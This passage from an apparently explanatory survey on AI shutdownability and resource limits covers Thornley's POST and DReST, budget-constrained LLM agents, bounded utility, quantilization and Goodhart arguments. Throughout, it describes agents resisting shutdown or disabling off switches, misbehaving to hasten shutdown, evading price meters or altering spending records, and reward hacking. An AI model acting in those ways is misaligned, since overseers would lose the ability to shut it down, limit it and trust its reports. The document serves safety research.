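4. Resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computation that the agent could have spent on its goal.
5. Spending those resources on the goal gives a result that is at least as good at every length and better at some, so the agent doesn't resist.

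Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| | Chance of stopping after step 1 | Paperclips in that case | Chance of stopping after step 2 | Paperclips in that case | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. An agent that is neutral about how long it runs compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, yielding 1 paperclip rather than 0 at one and 3 rather than 2 at the other.

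The same reasoning applies to the agent that could spend ten steps disabling its off switch. For any given run length of ten steps or more, disabling the switch produces ten fewer units. If the switch would still have a small chance of working after being disabled, a neutral agent does not disable it, whether the task lasts 200 steps or a million.

### Where the argument has gaps

Step 4 can fail by accident. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. An agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley accepts this concern but argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that people could more easily watch for the training of agents that aren't.

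Neutrality also has a gap if the agent treats surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power. In the paperclip case, an agent that resists and is still running at step 2 might conclude that it can make 10 paperclips there instead of 2. Resisting would then be better at the longer length and worse at the shorter one, so Neutrality would no longer rule it out. Thornley argues that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt, which in his example raises its chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%. This argument is less reassuring if a low-effort action, such as sending a single email, would be very effective.

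Neutrality also doesn't determine whether to build the equipment, since building is worse in short runs and better in long ones. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from some further assumptions. The agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

where the sums cover every possible length l, and u_l(X_l) is the expected utility of X in runs of that length. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. In Thornley's example, one action earns a user $1 at step 1, another earns $3 at step 2, and shutdown may come after either step. The first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

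Suppose a run in the building example may stop after any number of steps up to T, and utility is simply output. Working scores T(T + 1)/2 and building scores (T − 100)(T − 99), so the agent builds if T is at least 341. If T is 1,000, it builds even when its owner has just announced that the site will almost certainly close at step 50, which would leave it with no output. A designer can give some lengths more weight by changing the scale of their utilities, but later news doesn't change those weights. An agent that ignores the odds of shutdown has no reason to change those odds, but it also can't use them to plan.

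### DReST

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small task many times in a series, and each coin it collects earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen. The current run is number i in the series, N is the number of earlier runs that had the chosen length, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent had used every length equally often, N would equal (i − 1)/k and the first factor would be 1. The agent earns less for lengths it has used more often than this, and more for lengths it has used less often.

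With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that has always chosen the long run, and collects everything it can, faces these rewards:

| Run | Choose long again | Choose short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.17 |

Over 64 runs, always choosing the same length earns about 18.8 in total, while choosing by a fair coin flip earns about 66.9 on average. Strictly alternating between the lengths would also do well, but the agent can't do this because it sees the same thing at the start of every run and can't tell which run it is in.

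Thornley and colleagues measure the results with two scores. The Neutrality score measures how random the choice of length is:

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. (This is a measure of random choice, whereas the Neutrality condition is about not paying to influence shutdown.) The Usefulness score is

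Σ Pr(l) × (expected coins in runs of length l) / (highest possible expected coins in runs of length l)

Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected DReST reward over a series of at least two runs also gets the highest possible score on both measures.

The tests used gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves one cell at a time. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents with a conventional reward nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and took the best coin within reach either way. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the conventional agents.

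In a real task, m, the most an agent could achieve at each length, may be unknown. Thornley and colleagues therefore also trained agents without dividing by m. One length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin whose value varied. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

### Tests on neural networks and language models

Those agents stored a separate policy for each state of one small grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with DReST and tested them in situations they hadn't seen. These networks scored 11% or 18% higher on Usefulness than conventionally trained networks, depending on the learning algorithm. The conventional networks had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that random choice reduced overfitting.

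*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a fuller account posted in June 2026, adds tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In training, each prompt offered a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. The researchers then gave the models a new kind of choice, in which a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at each length. As in the paperclip case, doing so raised the expected score.

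| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The middle row matters most because it supports Thornley's prediction that an agent trained to choose randomly between lengths will also become less willing to make sacrifices for a longer one. But Neutrality requires that the agent never make such sacrifices. A model with a 23% chance of making one at each opportunity has a 93% chance of doing so at least once in ten. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better at every length, so it may partly have learned to avoid influencing shutdown altogether.

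These models chose from labelled options and had no long task to protect. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, which could make tests more realistic.

POST is meant as a safeguard for agents whose other goals have gone wrong, so it helps only if it is easier to instil than good goals are. The researchers think it may be, because the condition is simple and developers can easily observe a run's length, but they haven't yet tested this. Even accurate rewards wouldn't expose an agent that has a long-term goal but chooses run lengths at random until its release.

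### Agents that seek shutdown and goals that expire

Thornley and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson to give an agent the goal of being shut down and make useful work the means to that goal. Such an agent has no reason to disable its off switch, but it has a reason to seek shutdown early. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model by Martin and colleagues in which every reward is negative except at shutdown, where it is zero. An agent in this model shuts down immediately if it can.

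The developers must therefore control access to shutdown. Suppose they promise to shut the agent down once it has produced 1,000 units. The fastest honest plan is to build first and finish at step 600. But if wrecking the site would make the developers shut the agent down at step 1, it has a reason to wreck the site, as would an agent that receives −1 for every step. Thornley and colleagues describe deliberate bad behaviour as one way an advanced agent could hasten its own shutdown. The developers can end this misbehaviour by giving the agent the shutdown it wants, whereas they can't end the misbehaviour of an agent that wants to keep running by giving it what it wants. Even so, the damage may already be done.

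David Dalrymple suggested in 2022 that designers use goals with a time limit, so that after some period the agent prefers to shut down. This expiry date is fixed, unlike the myopic agent's 150-step window, which moves forward with the agent. Before that date, the agent still has the usual reasons to resist shutdown, so in the off-switch example it would disable the switch unless the date was close.

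The failure peculiar to this design is that the agent ignores losses that come after the date. Suppose the agent can run its equipment at double speed for the last 50 steps, earning 100 extra units, but this ruins a site that could have earned its owner 10,000 units later. The agent does it because it gives no weight to anything after step 1,000. Sam parties on the last weekend for the same reason. A POST agent can avoid this mistake if its preferences between runs of the same length depend on the condition in which it leaves the site.

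### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that POST agents gain safety by performing poorly. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A conventional agent presses it and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. It still gets a perfect Usefulness score, because the score compares it only with agents whose runs had the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

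The agent can lose any number of coins. If it splits evenly between two lengths, it still collects, on average, at least half of what the longer run offers. But if it splits evenly among ten lengths and only the longest pays anything, it collects a tenth on average.

Thornley's argument about lotteries partly addresses this problem. Outside a gridworld, the agent wouldn't stop at random, because it would never directly choose how long to run. The drawback would instead be that the agent would refuse to give up anything for a longer run, even if its owner wanted it to.

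Thorstad compares such an agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. The dodger overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley considers a similar case, in which a car owner refuses to pay $10 to protect the car because, whether or not the windshield gets smashed, not paying leaves them $10 better off. He replies that this is a mistake only because the owner would rather pay and have an intact windshield than not pay and have a smashed one. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run. This defends the agent against the charge of irrationality, but its users may well have that preference.

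Those people can often get the longer run themselves by leaving the agent switched on. The loss is more serious when only the agent can keep the work going, for instance by taking ten steps to make a repair that prevents a breakdown. If the designer counts a breakdown as the end of the run, the repair lowers output at every run length, and a neutral agent won't make it. If the run instead continues after a breakdown with nothing produced, the repair raises output in long runs, and an agent that follows Neutrality+ will make it when enough long runs are possible. Designers can avoid part of the loss by counting only deliberate shutdown as the end of a run.

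## Limits on resources and on how much is enough

An agent that doesn't care how long it runs may still use all the money, energy and computation it can get. A designer can limit the resources the agent may use or limit its goal. An agent with 50 kg of steel and the goal of making as many chairs as possible stops when the steel runs out, but it would use more if it could get it. If its goal is to make only ten chairs, it may leave most of the steel unused.

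### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP gives each action a cost as well as a reward and keeps separate totals for the two. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ B

Here c is the cost at each step, B is the budget, and E is the average over all random outcomes. Since the costs aren't part of the reward, no reward, however large, can justify exceeding the budget.

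Suppose the equipment in the building example needs 50 kg of steel, the task lasts 1,000 steps, and steel use may average at most 30 kg per run. Building first earns 1,800 units and working throughout earns 1,000. The best policy is to build with probability 0.6, which uses 30 kg and earns 1,480 units on average. But 60% of runs use 50 kg, which is acceptable for a company with hundreds of sites but impossible for a single site that has only 30 kg.

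One way to solve such problems is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each kg of steel it uses, and adjust the penalty until average use meets the budget. In this example the right penalty is 16 units per kg, because 50 kg of steel gains the agent 800 units. With a smaller penalty the agent always builds, and with a larger one it never does. At 16 the two plans are equally good, so it can mix them. Learning algorithms can find the penalty by trial, raising it whenever the policy uses too much steel, but the agent may exceed its budget in the meantime.

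### The remaining budget as part of the state

To keep every run within budget, the designer can add the remaining budget to the state and rule out any action the agent can't afford. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, do this for language-model agents that answer questions by searching. The agent has one budget for the tokens it writes and another for tool calls, which are requests to an outside program such as a search engine. After each action a, both balances change by the same rule:

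b(t + 1) = b(t) − C(a)

Suppose an agent has 3,000 tokens and 2 tool calls. A search uses 1,000 tokens and 1 call, and writing the answer uses 1,500 tokens. The agent's chance of being right is 50% without a search, 70% after one and 80% after two. After the first search it has 2,000 tokens and 1 call left. A second search would leave only 1,000 tokens, too few to write the answer, so the agent should answer now. An agent that started with 4,000 tokens should search again. A policy that ignored how many tokens were left would have to make the same choice in both cases.

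Adding budgets to the state makes planning harder. If an agent can have up to 10,000 tokens and 10 calls left, there are 110,011 possible pairs of balances for every state of the task. A planner can reduce the number of pairs by rounding balances down, for instance to the nearest 500 tokens.

Li and colleagues use a rule of thumb instead of solving the full problem. Their program, BAVT, keeps several partial lines of reasoning and has the model score each one. The model judges how much the latest step added, because models tend to be overconfident when they rate their progress as a whole. BAVT then chooses which line to extend, with probabilities proportional to

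score^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget that remains, using whichever of the two budgets is closer to running out. Given two lines with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, it picks the better one 57% of the time with a full budget, 76% with a quarter left and 95% with a tenth left. It therefore explores early and concentrates on its best line as the budget runs out.

On four sets of questions that take several searches to answer, BAVT consistently outperformed a baseline that ran many complete attempts in parallel. With a low budget, it did better than the baseline did with four times the resources. The tests covered only question answering, where a wasted search uses up resources but does no other harm.

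### Whether language models keep to a budget

A developer could instead tell the model its budget and trust it to comply. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 and about 20 tools randomly priced between 5 and 50 per call. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent stayed within budget.

| | GPT 4.1 mini | GPT 5 nano |
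|---|---|---|
| Not told the prices | 34.5% | 24.7% |
| Told the prices and its spending so far | 67.2% | 87.6% |
| Outside program blocks overspending | 100% | 100% |

The information helped a great deal, but GPT 4.1 mini still overspent on about a third of the tasks. A more capable model might comply more often than these small ones, but the information would act as a hard limit only if the model complied every time.

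Liu and colleagues' own program, INTENT, also checks whether the agent can afford the rest of its plan. It simulates the plan as though every tool call worked, then divides each call's price by its estimated chance of success to allow for retries. A call that costs 10 and works 40% of the time counts as 25. If the total exceeds the remaining budget, INTENT blocks the next call and shows the agent why. These estimates can be wrong, so a simpler rule guarantees that the agent stays within budget by blocking any call that costs more than the remaining balance.

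With INTENT, GPT 4.1 mini solved 64% of the tasks, compared with 31% when it was only told the prices. GPT 5 nano solved 76%, compared with 49%. The models used 1.7 and 2.4 times as many tokens with INTENT as they did without price information, so the extra computation offsets part of the savings on tools.

An agent can also exceed limits enforced from outside. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose that developers give each agent a written specification of its inputs, outputs, permitted tools, resource limits, duration, success criteria and stopping conditions. The agent's prompts show the resources it has left, and a separate monitor halts it when it reaches a limit. But the monitor receives the token count for a model call only after the call ends. In one test, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Capping the length of each answer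 at the remaining token budget would reduce such overruns.

An agent could also exceed its limit by delegating work, so Ye and Tan require that the budgets it gives its subagents add up to no more than its own. In 50 runs with three agents, no allocation broke this rule. They cite a case from late 2025 in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill. A shared budget would have ended that loop even if no one had foreseen it.

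Ye and Tan also compared agents with and without such a contract on 70 programming problems. Agents with a contract used 90% fewer tokens on average. They solved 53% of the problems, compared with 60% for agents without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agents with a contract could make at most three attempts at each problem while the others could make six, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the token budget from that of the limit on attempts. The sample of 70 problems is also too small to rule out a real drop in the success rate.

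### Knowing when a task is out of reach

A hard limit stops a hopeless run only after the agent has used its whole budget. An agent that could estimate what resources it still needed could stop sooner or ask for more. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. They recorded each model solving puzzles, searching the web, repairing software or managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed the record and asked the model at each turn to give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible.

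Success at the tasks correlated weakly with the quality of these estimates, at about 0.35. (The paper gives that figure in one place for the cost ranges and in another for predictions of whether the task could be finished.) On the search task, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 76%, but its ranges contained the true cost only 23% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly less often, but its ranges contained the true cost 37% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable agent is better at estimating its costs.

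All five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Even these poor warnings were useful. Stopping a run the first time the model declared it impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings would have been largest for GPT-5.2, which also gave the most false alarms. These figures exclude the tokens used to make the estimates, so the net benefit would be smaller.

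Training on examples raised a small model's accuracy at predicting whether it would finish a puzzle from about 26% to 90%. Its predicted ranges for resource use improved much less, and after further training they contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, regards runaway spending as a sign that something is missing from computer systems. An operating system can limit a program's memory or running time, but it has no information about the program's goal or whether that goal is worth the cost. Foster argues that agents need budgets connected to their goals. Such budgets could differ between an agent one step from finishing and one stuck in a loop.

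But a budget doesn't change the agent's goal. If a single site has a hard limit of 30 kg of steel, and another 20 kg would let the agent build and earn 800 more units, the agent has a reason to persuade someone to raise the limit or to find steel that nobody is counting.

### Wanting a limited amount

To remove that reason, a designer can give the agent a bounded utility, meaning a score that can't exceed some maximum, but the score must also stop rising at some point. If the score for producing x units is 1 − e^(−x/1000), it never exceeds 1 but always rises, so the agent always prefers to produce more. A score that stops rising gives the agent a point at which to stop, as the cap on earnings did for the agent that could build repeatedly.

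Suppose the agent scores 1 for producing at least 1,000 units in 1,000 steps and 0 otherwise. Working throughout just reaches the target and building first exceeds it, so both score 1 and the agent has no reason to build. Now suppose each working step has a 0.1% chance of producing nothing. Working throughout then meets the target only if no step fails, which has a probability of about 37%. Building first requires only 500 successful steps out of 900, so it is almost certain to meet the target. The agent therefore builds first, even though producing more than 1,000 units still doesn't raise its score.

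Nick Bostrom has argued that a finite target may not limit an agent's use of resources, because the agent can never be completely sure that it has reached the target. It may have miscounted, or its sensors may be faulty. If nothing else matters to it, raising its certainty from 0.999 to 0.9999 is worth any amount of resources, and so is the next improvement after that. An agent whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips could keep building instruments to count them.

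Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. An agent that requires only a 99% chance of success can stop searching once it finds a plan that meets this threshold. But the rule also permits a plan that uses a thousand times as many resources to reach 99.9999%, since that plan meets the threshold too. The agent's choice between them then depends on how it searches. The designer can fix this by requiring the plan that meets the threshold with the fewest resources, but the agent then needs a way to measure resource use.

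### A price on resources

Suppose the chance of missing the target falls by a factor of ten with every 1,000 units of resources the agent spends. Success is worth 1, and the designer subtracts one millionth for each unit spent.

| Resources spent | Chance of success | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.988 |
| 3,000 | 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.996 |
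| 4,000 | 0.9999 | 0.004 | 0.9959 |
| 5,000 | 0.99999 | 0.005 | 0.99499 |

Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0009 to the chance of success and costs 0.001, so the agent doesn't do it. The best amount to spend is about 3,362 units, which gives a 99.96% chance of success. Without the price, there is no best amount. (The same calculation told an agent when to stop thinking.)

Unlike a budget, the price limits how many units are useful to the agent. With a budget of 2,000 units and no price, the agent uses all 2,000 and would benefit from more. With the price, it has no use for more than 3,362 units, even if its owner offers a million.

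This works because success adds at most 1 to the agent's utility. With this penalty per unit, no plan can justify using more than a million units, whatever the agent believes about its chances. If utility had no upper limit, a large enough reward could justify any amount of resource use. The penalty and the bounded utility limit resource use only in combination.

The price has to apply to everything the agent can use. If the agent finds unmetered electricity, or learns to change the record of what it has spent, further certainty becomes free and Bostrom's objection fully applies again. Before evading the price, the agent can expect a net value of about 0.9962. Afterwards, it can get as close to 1 as it likes, minus the cost of evasion, so evasion is worthwhile if it costs less than about 3,800 units.

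The bounded utility gives the agent little to gain from evasion. If evasion carries a penalty of 1 and the agent expects a 1% chance of being caught, its expected loss is 0.01, more than twice what it could gain. An agent with an unbounded goal might gain enough to make the same risk worthwhile. But the penalty won't deter an agent that is confident nobody will notice, and an agent capable of taking resources unnoticed may be right to be confident. The designer also has to choose which resources to count. Counting only electricity encourages the agent to use other people's time instead.

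### Quantilization

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, another way to make an agent optimize less. MIRI illustrates the problem with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful human trader, would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by utility, keeps the top-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of that probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1 the agent imitates the source, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

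If P(x) is the base probability of plan x and Q(x) is the quantilizer's, then

Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q

because the agent spreads the same probabilities over a share q of the original distribution. Multiplying both sides by the harm that each plan does and adding up over all the plans gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

provided that no plan's harm is negative. At q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. The designer doesn't have to know which plans are harmful or how to measure the harm.

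Suppose there are 10,000 trading plans, all equally likely under the base distribution, and only the most profitable one crashes the market. A maximizer always chooses that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so it causes a crash 1% of the time, which is 100 times the base rate. With q = 0.1, the risk falls to 0.1%, but the typical plan is less profitable.

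*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The pick is probably safe even if nobody can say which apple is bad. The paper also raises the harder question of where a trusted distribution comes from. Records of human behaviour are a natural choice for everyday tasks. They are less useful for a task that no person has done, because almost nothing in the records would accomplish it.

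Long tasks weaken the guarantee because small risks add up over repeated choices. If the agent quantilizes each action in a plan separately, the factors of 1/q multiply. Over ten actions at q = 0.01, a particular sequence can become up to 10^20 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the bound is useless. The agent has to choose among whole plans instead, which requires the designer to have a trusted distribution over them.

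The base distribution also determines whether quantilization reduces power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses and gives them a base distribution in which all outcomes are equally likely. In the earlier fork, with one lasting state on the left and two on the right, such a quantilizer goes right two thirds of the time on average over random goals, as often as a maximizer does, whatever the value of q. If the base distribution instead comes from a trusted source that goes right only once in 1,000 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 goes right at most 10% of the time.

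The same reasoning partly answers Bostrom's objection. If the source has a 1 in a million chance of using resources without limit to become more certain, the quantilizer's chance is at most 1 in 10,000. This bound doesn't rely on a penalty for using resources, which an agent could evade.

Choosing q is still a problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent that may be receiving false rewards. The agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If the threshold is too high, only states with false rewards may pass. The agent does poorly if it is too low. The paper leaves open when an agent could set this threshold for itself.

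### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also subtract a penalty for changing the world in ways the task doesn't require:

reward − λ × (distance between the resulting state and a baseline)

The baseline is often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets the penalty's weight. One version, attainable utility preservation, measures the change in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. The equipment in the building example would double the agent's output of chairs or bricks, so building it incurs a penalty whatever the agent is making. Disabling an off switch also incurs a penalty, because it improves the agent's chances of achieving most goals.

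This is close to a direct penalty on gaining power. But as with the off switch, no one-time penalty is large enough to deter the agent over every horizon unless the agent discounts future rewards.

If the baseline is the world in which the agent did nothing, a simple side-effect penalty discourages the agent from putting out a house fire, because the saved house counts as a change. If the penalty measures only what the agent itself could achieve, the agent might also avoid it by building a second machine to do the work. Like prices, side-effect penalties limit only the changes that the designer's measure includes.

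### Whether language models stop at enough

Language models have no explicit utility function to bound, so researchers have to observe whether they stop. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave models simple tasks that last many steps and punish excess. The fuller account by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, reports the results for two models:

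| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that grows back | Moderate failure: one model took too much, the other too little |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Mostly successful |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | Often pushed one far past its target, sometimes neglecting the other |
| Harvest two goods, each worth less the more one has | Often maximized one and ignored the other |

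At every step the models received a written reward that correctly reflected the task, so a model that took too much of something could see its reward fall. The models often behaved well for many steps before failing, and they usually didn't recover afterward. In one case, a model took increasing amounts of the same good at each step. The failures came long before the conversation's history filled the models' context windows.

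The last task shows how adding up the amounts of goods, rather than their values, could produce such behaviour. Suppose an agent can collect 10 units in total of two goods, and the value of each good is the square root of its amount. Five of each are worth 2√5, or about 4.5, while ten of one are worth about 3.2. If the agent adds the amounts, it scores both choices as 10 and has no reason to balance the two goods. Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that developers train models with simple sums of this kind, but they haven't tested this explanation.

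Pihlakas and colleagues also suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions. A model that has just increased its harvest twice might increase it again, which could produce runaway behaviour without any tendency to maximize. This explanation fits the findings that some models fell into needless repetitive cycles and that an explicit reminder to balance the two goods improved performance considerably, though failures still occurred. The researchers also cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which every model had some runs that went wrong. The causes included misread delivery dates and forgotten orders, which don't resemble maximization.

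The experiments are good evidence that a model's early moderation doesn't guarantee moderation later, but weaker evidence that the models have unbounded goals. A useful test would start models from histories that someone else wrote, some balanced and some already excessive. If the models fail because they copy their history, they should mostly continue whichever pattern they are given.

### The case for a limit on optimization

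These limits apply to an agent's choices. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose models in the first place. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The argument runs as follows:

1. The objective that developers write down never fully captures what they want.
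2. Training never fully achieves that objective either, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the training algorithm stops short of the best solution.
3. There is therefore always a gap between what developers intend and what the model does.
4. Under strong optimization, such a gap can make results worse by the developers' own standards even as the measured score improves.
5. Nobody can determine beforehand where this starts.
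6. For capable agents, the result could be an irreversible loss of control, so developers need a principled limit.

Current training provides good evidence for the fourth step. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that when developers train too hard against a model of human preferences (a reward model), the score keeps rising while real quality levels off and then falls. Leo Gao and colleagues found that the gap between score and quality grows predictably, and later work found similar declines in methods that don't use a separate reward model.

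Those results also qualify the fifth step. If the decline follows a regular curve, developers can check quality with independent tests and stop optimizing when it begins to fall. This is reasonable for a chatbot whose answers get worse, because the damage is visible and reversible, but it may fail in the cases that concern Maier and colleagues. *Embedded Agency* points out that some failures don't appear until optimization is powerful enough, including those where a system works against its designers' measure.

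The step from a gap to a catastrophe is the weakest part of the argument. Maier and colleagues say that severe failure is plausibly the default, since only narrow conditions are known to rule it out. But those conditions may hold even if no one has shown that they do, and many imperfect systems remain useful when people improve them. Their conclusion also depends on instrumental convergence, and therefore on how strongly an agent's other values restrain it.

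If nobody can locate the point where the measure breaks down, developers can't know whether a proposed limit on training lies below it. They could set the limit very low, which would make the agent much less useful, or raise it gradually and test at each stage, which works only if early failures are visible and survivable. Quantilization avoids this problem for individual decisions because its bound holds no matter where the measure breaks down. However, it needs a trusted base distribution, and nobody has one for tasks that go far beyond what people already do.
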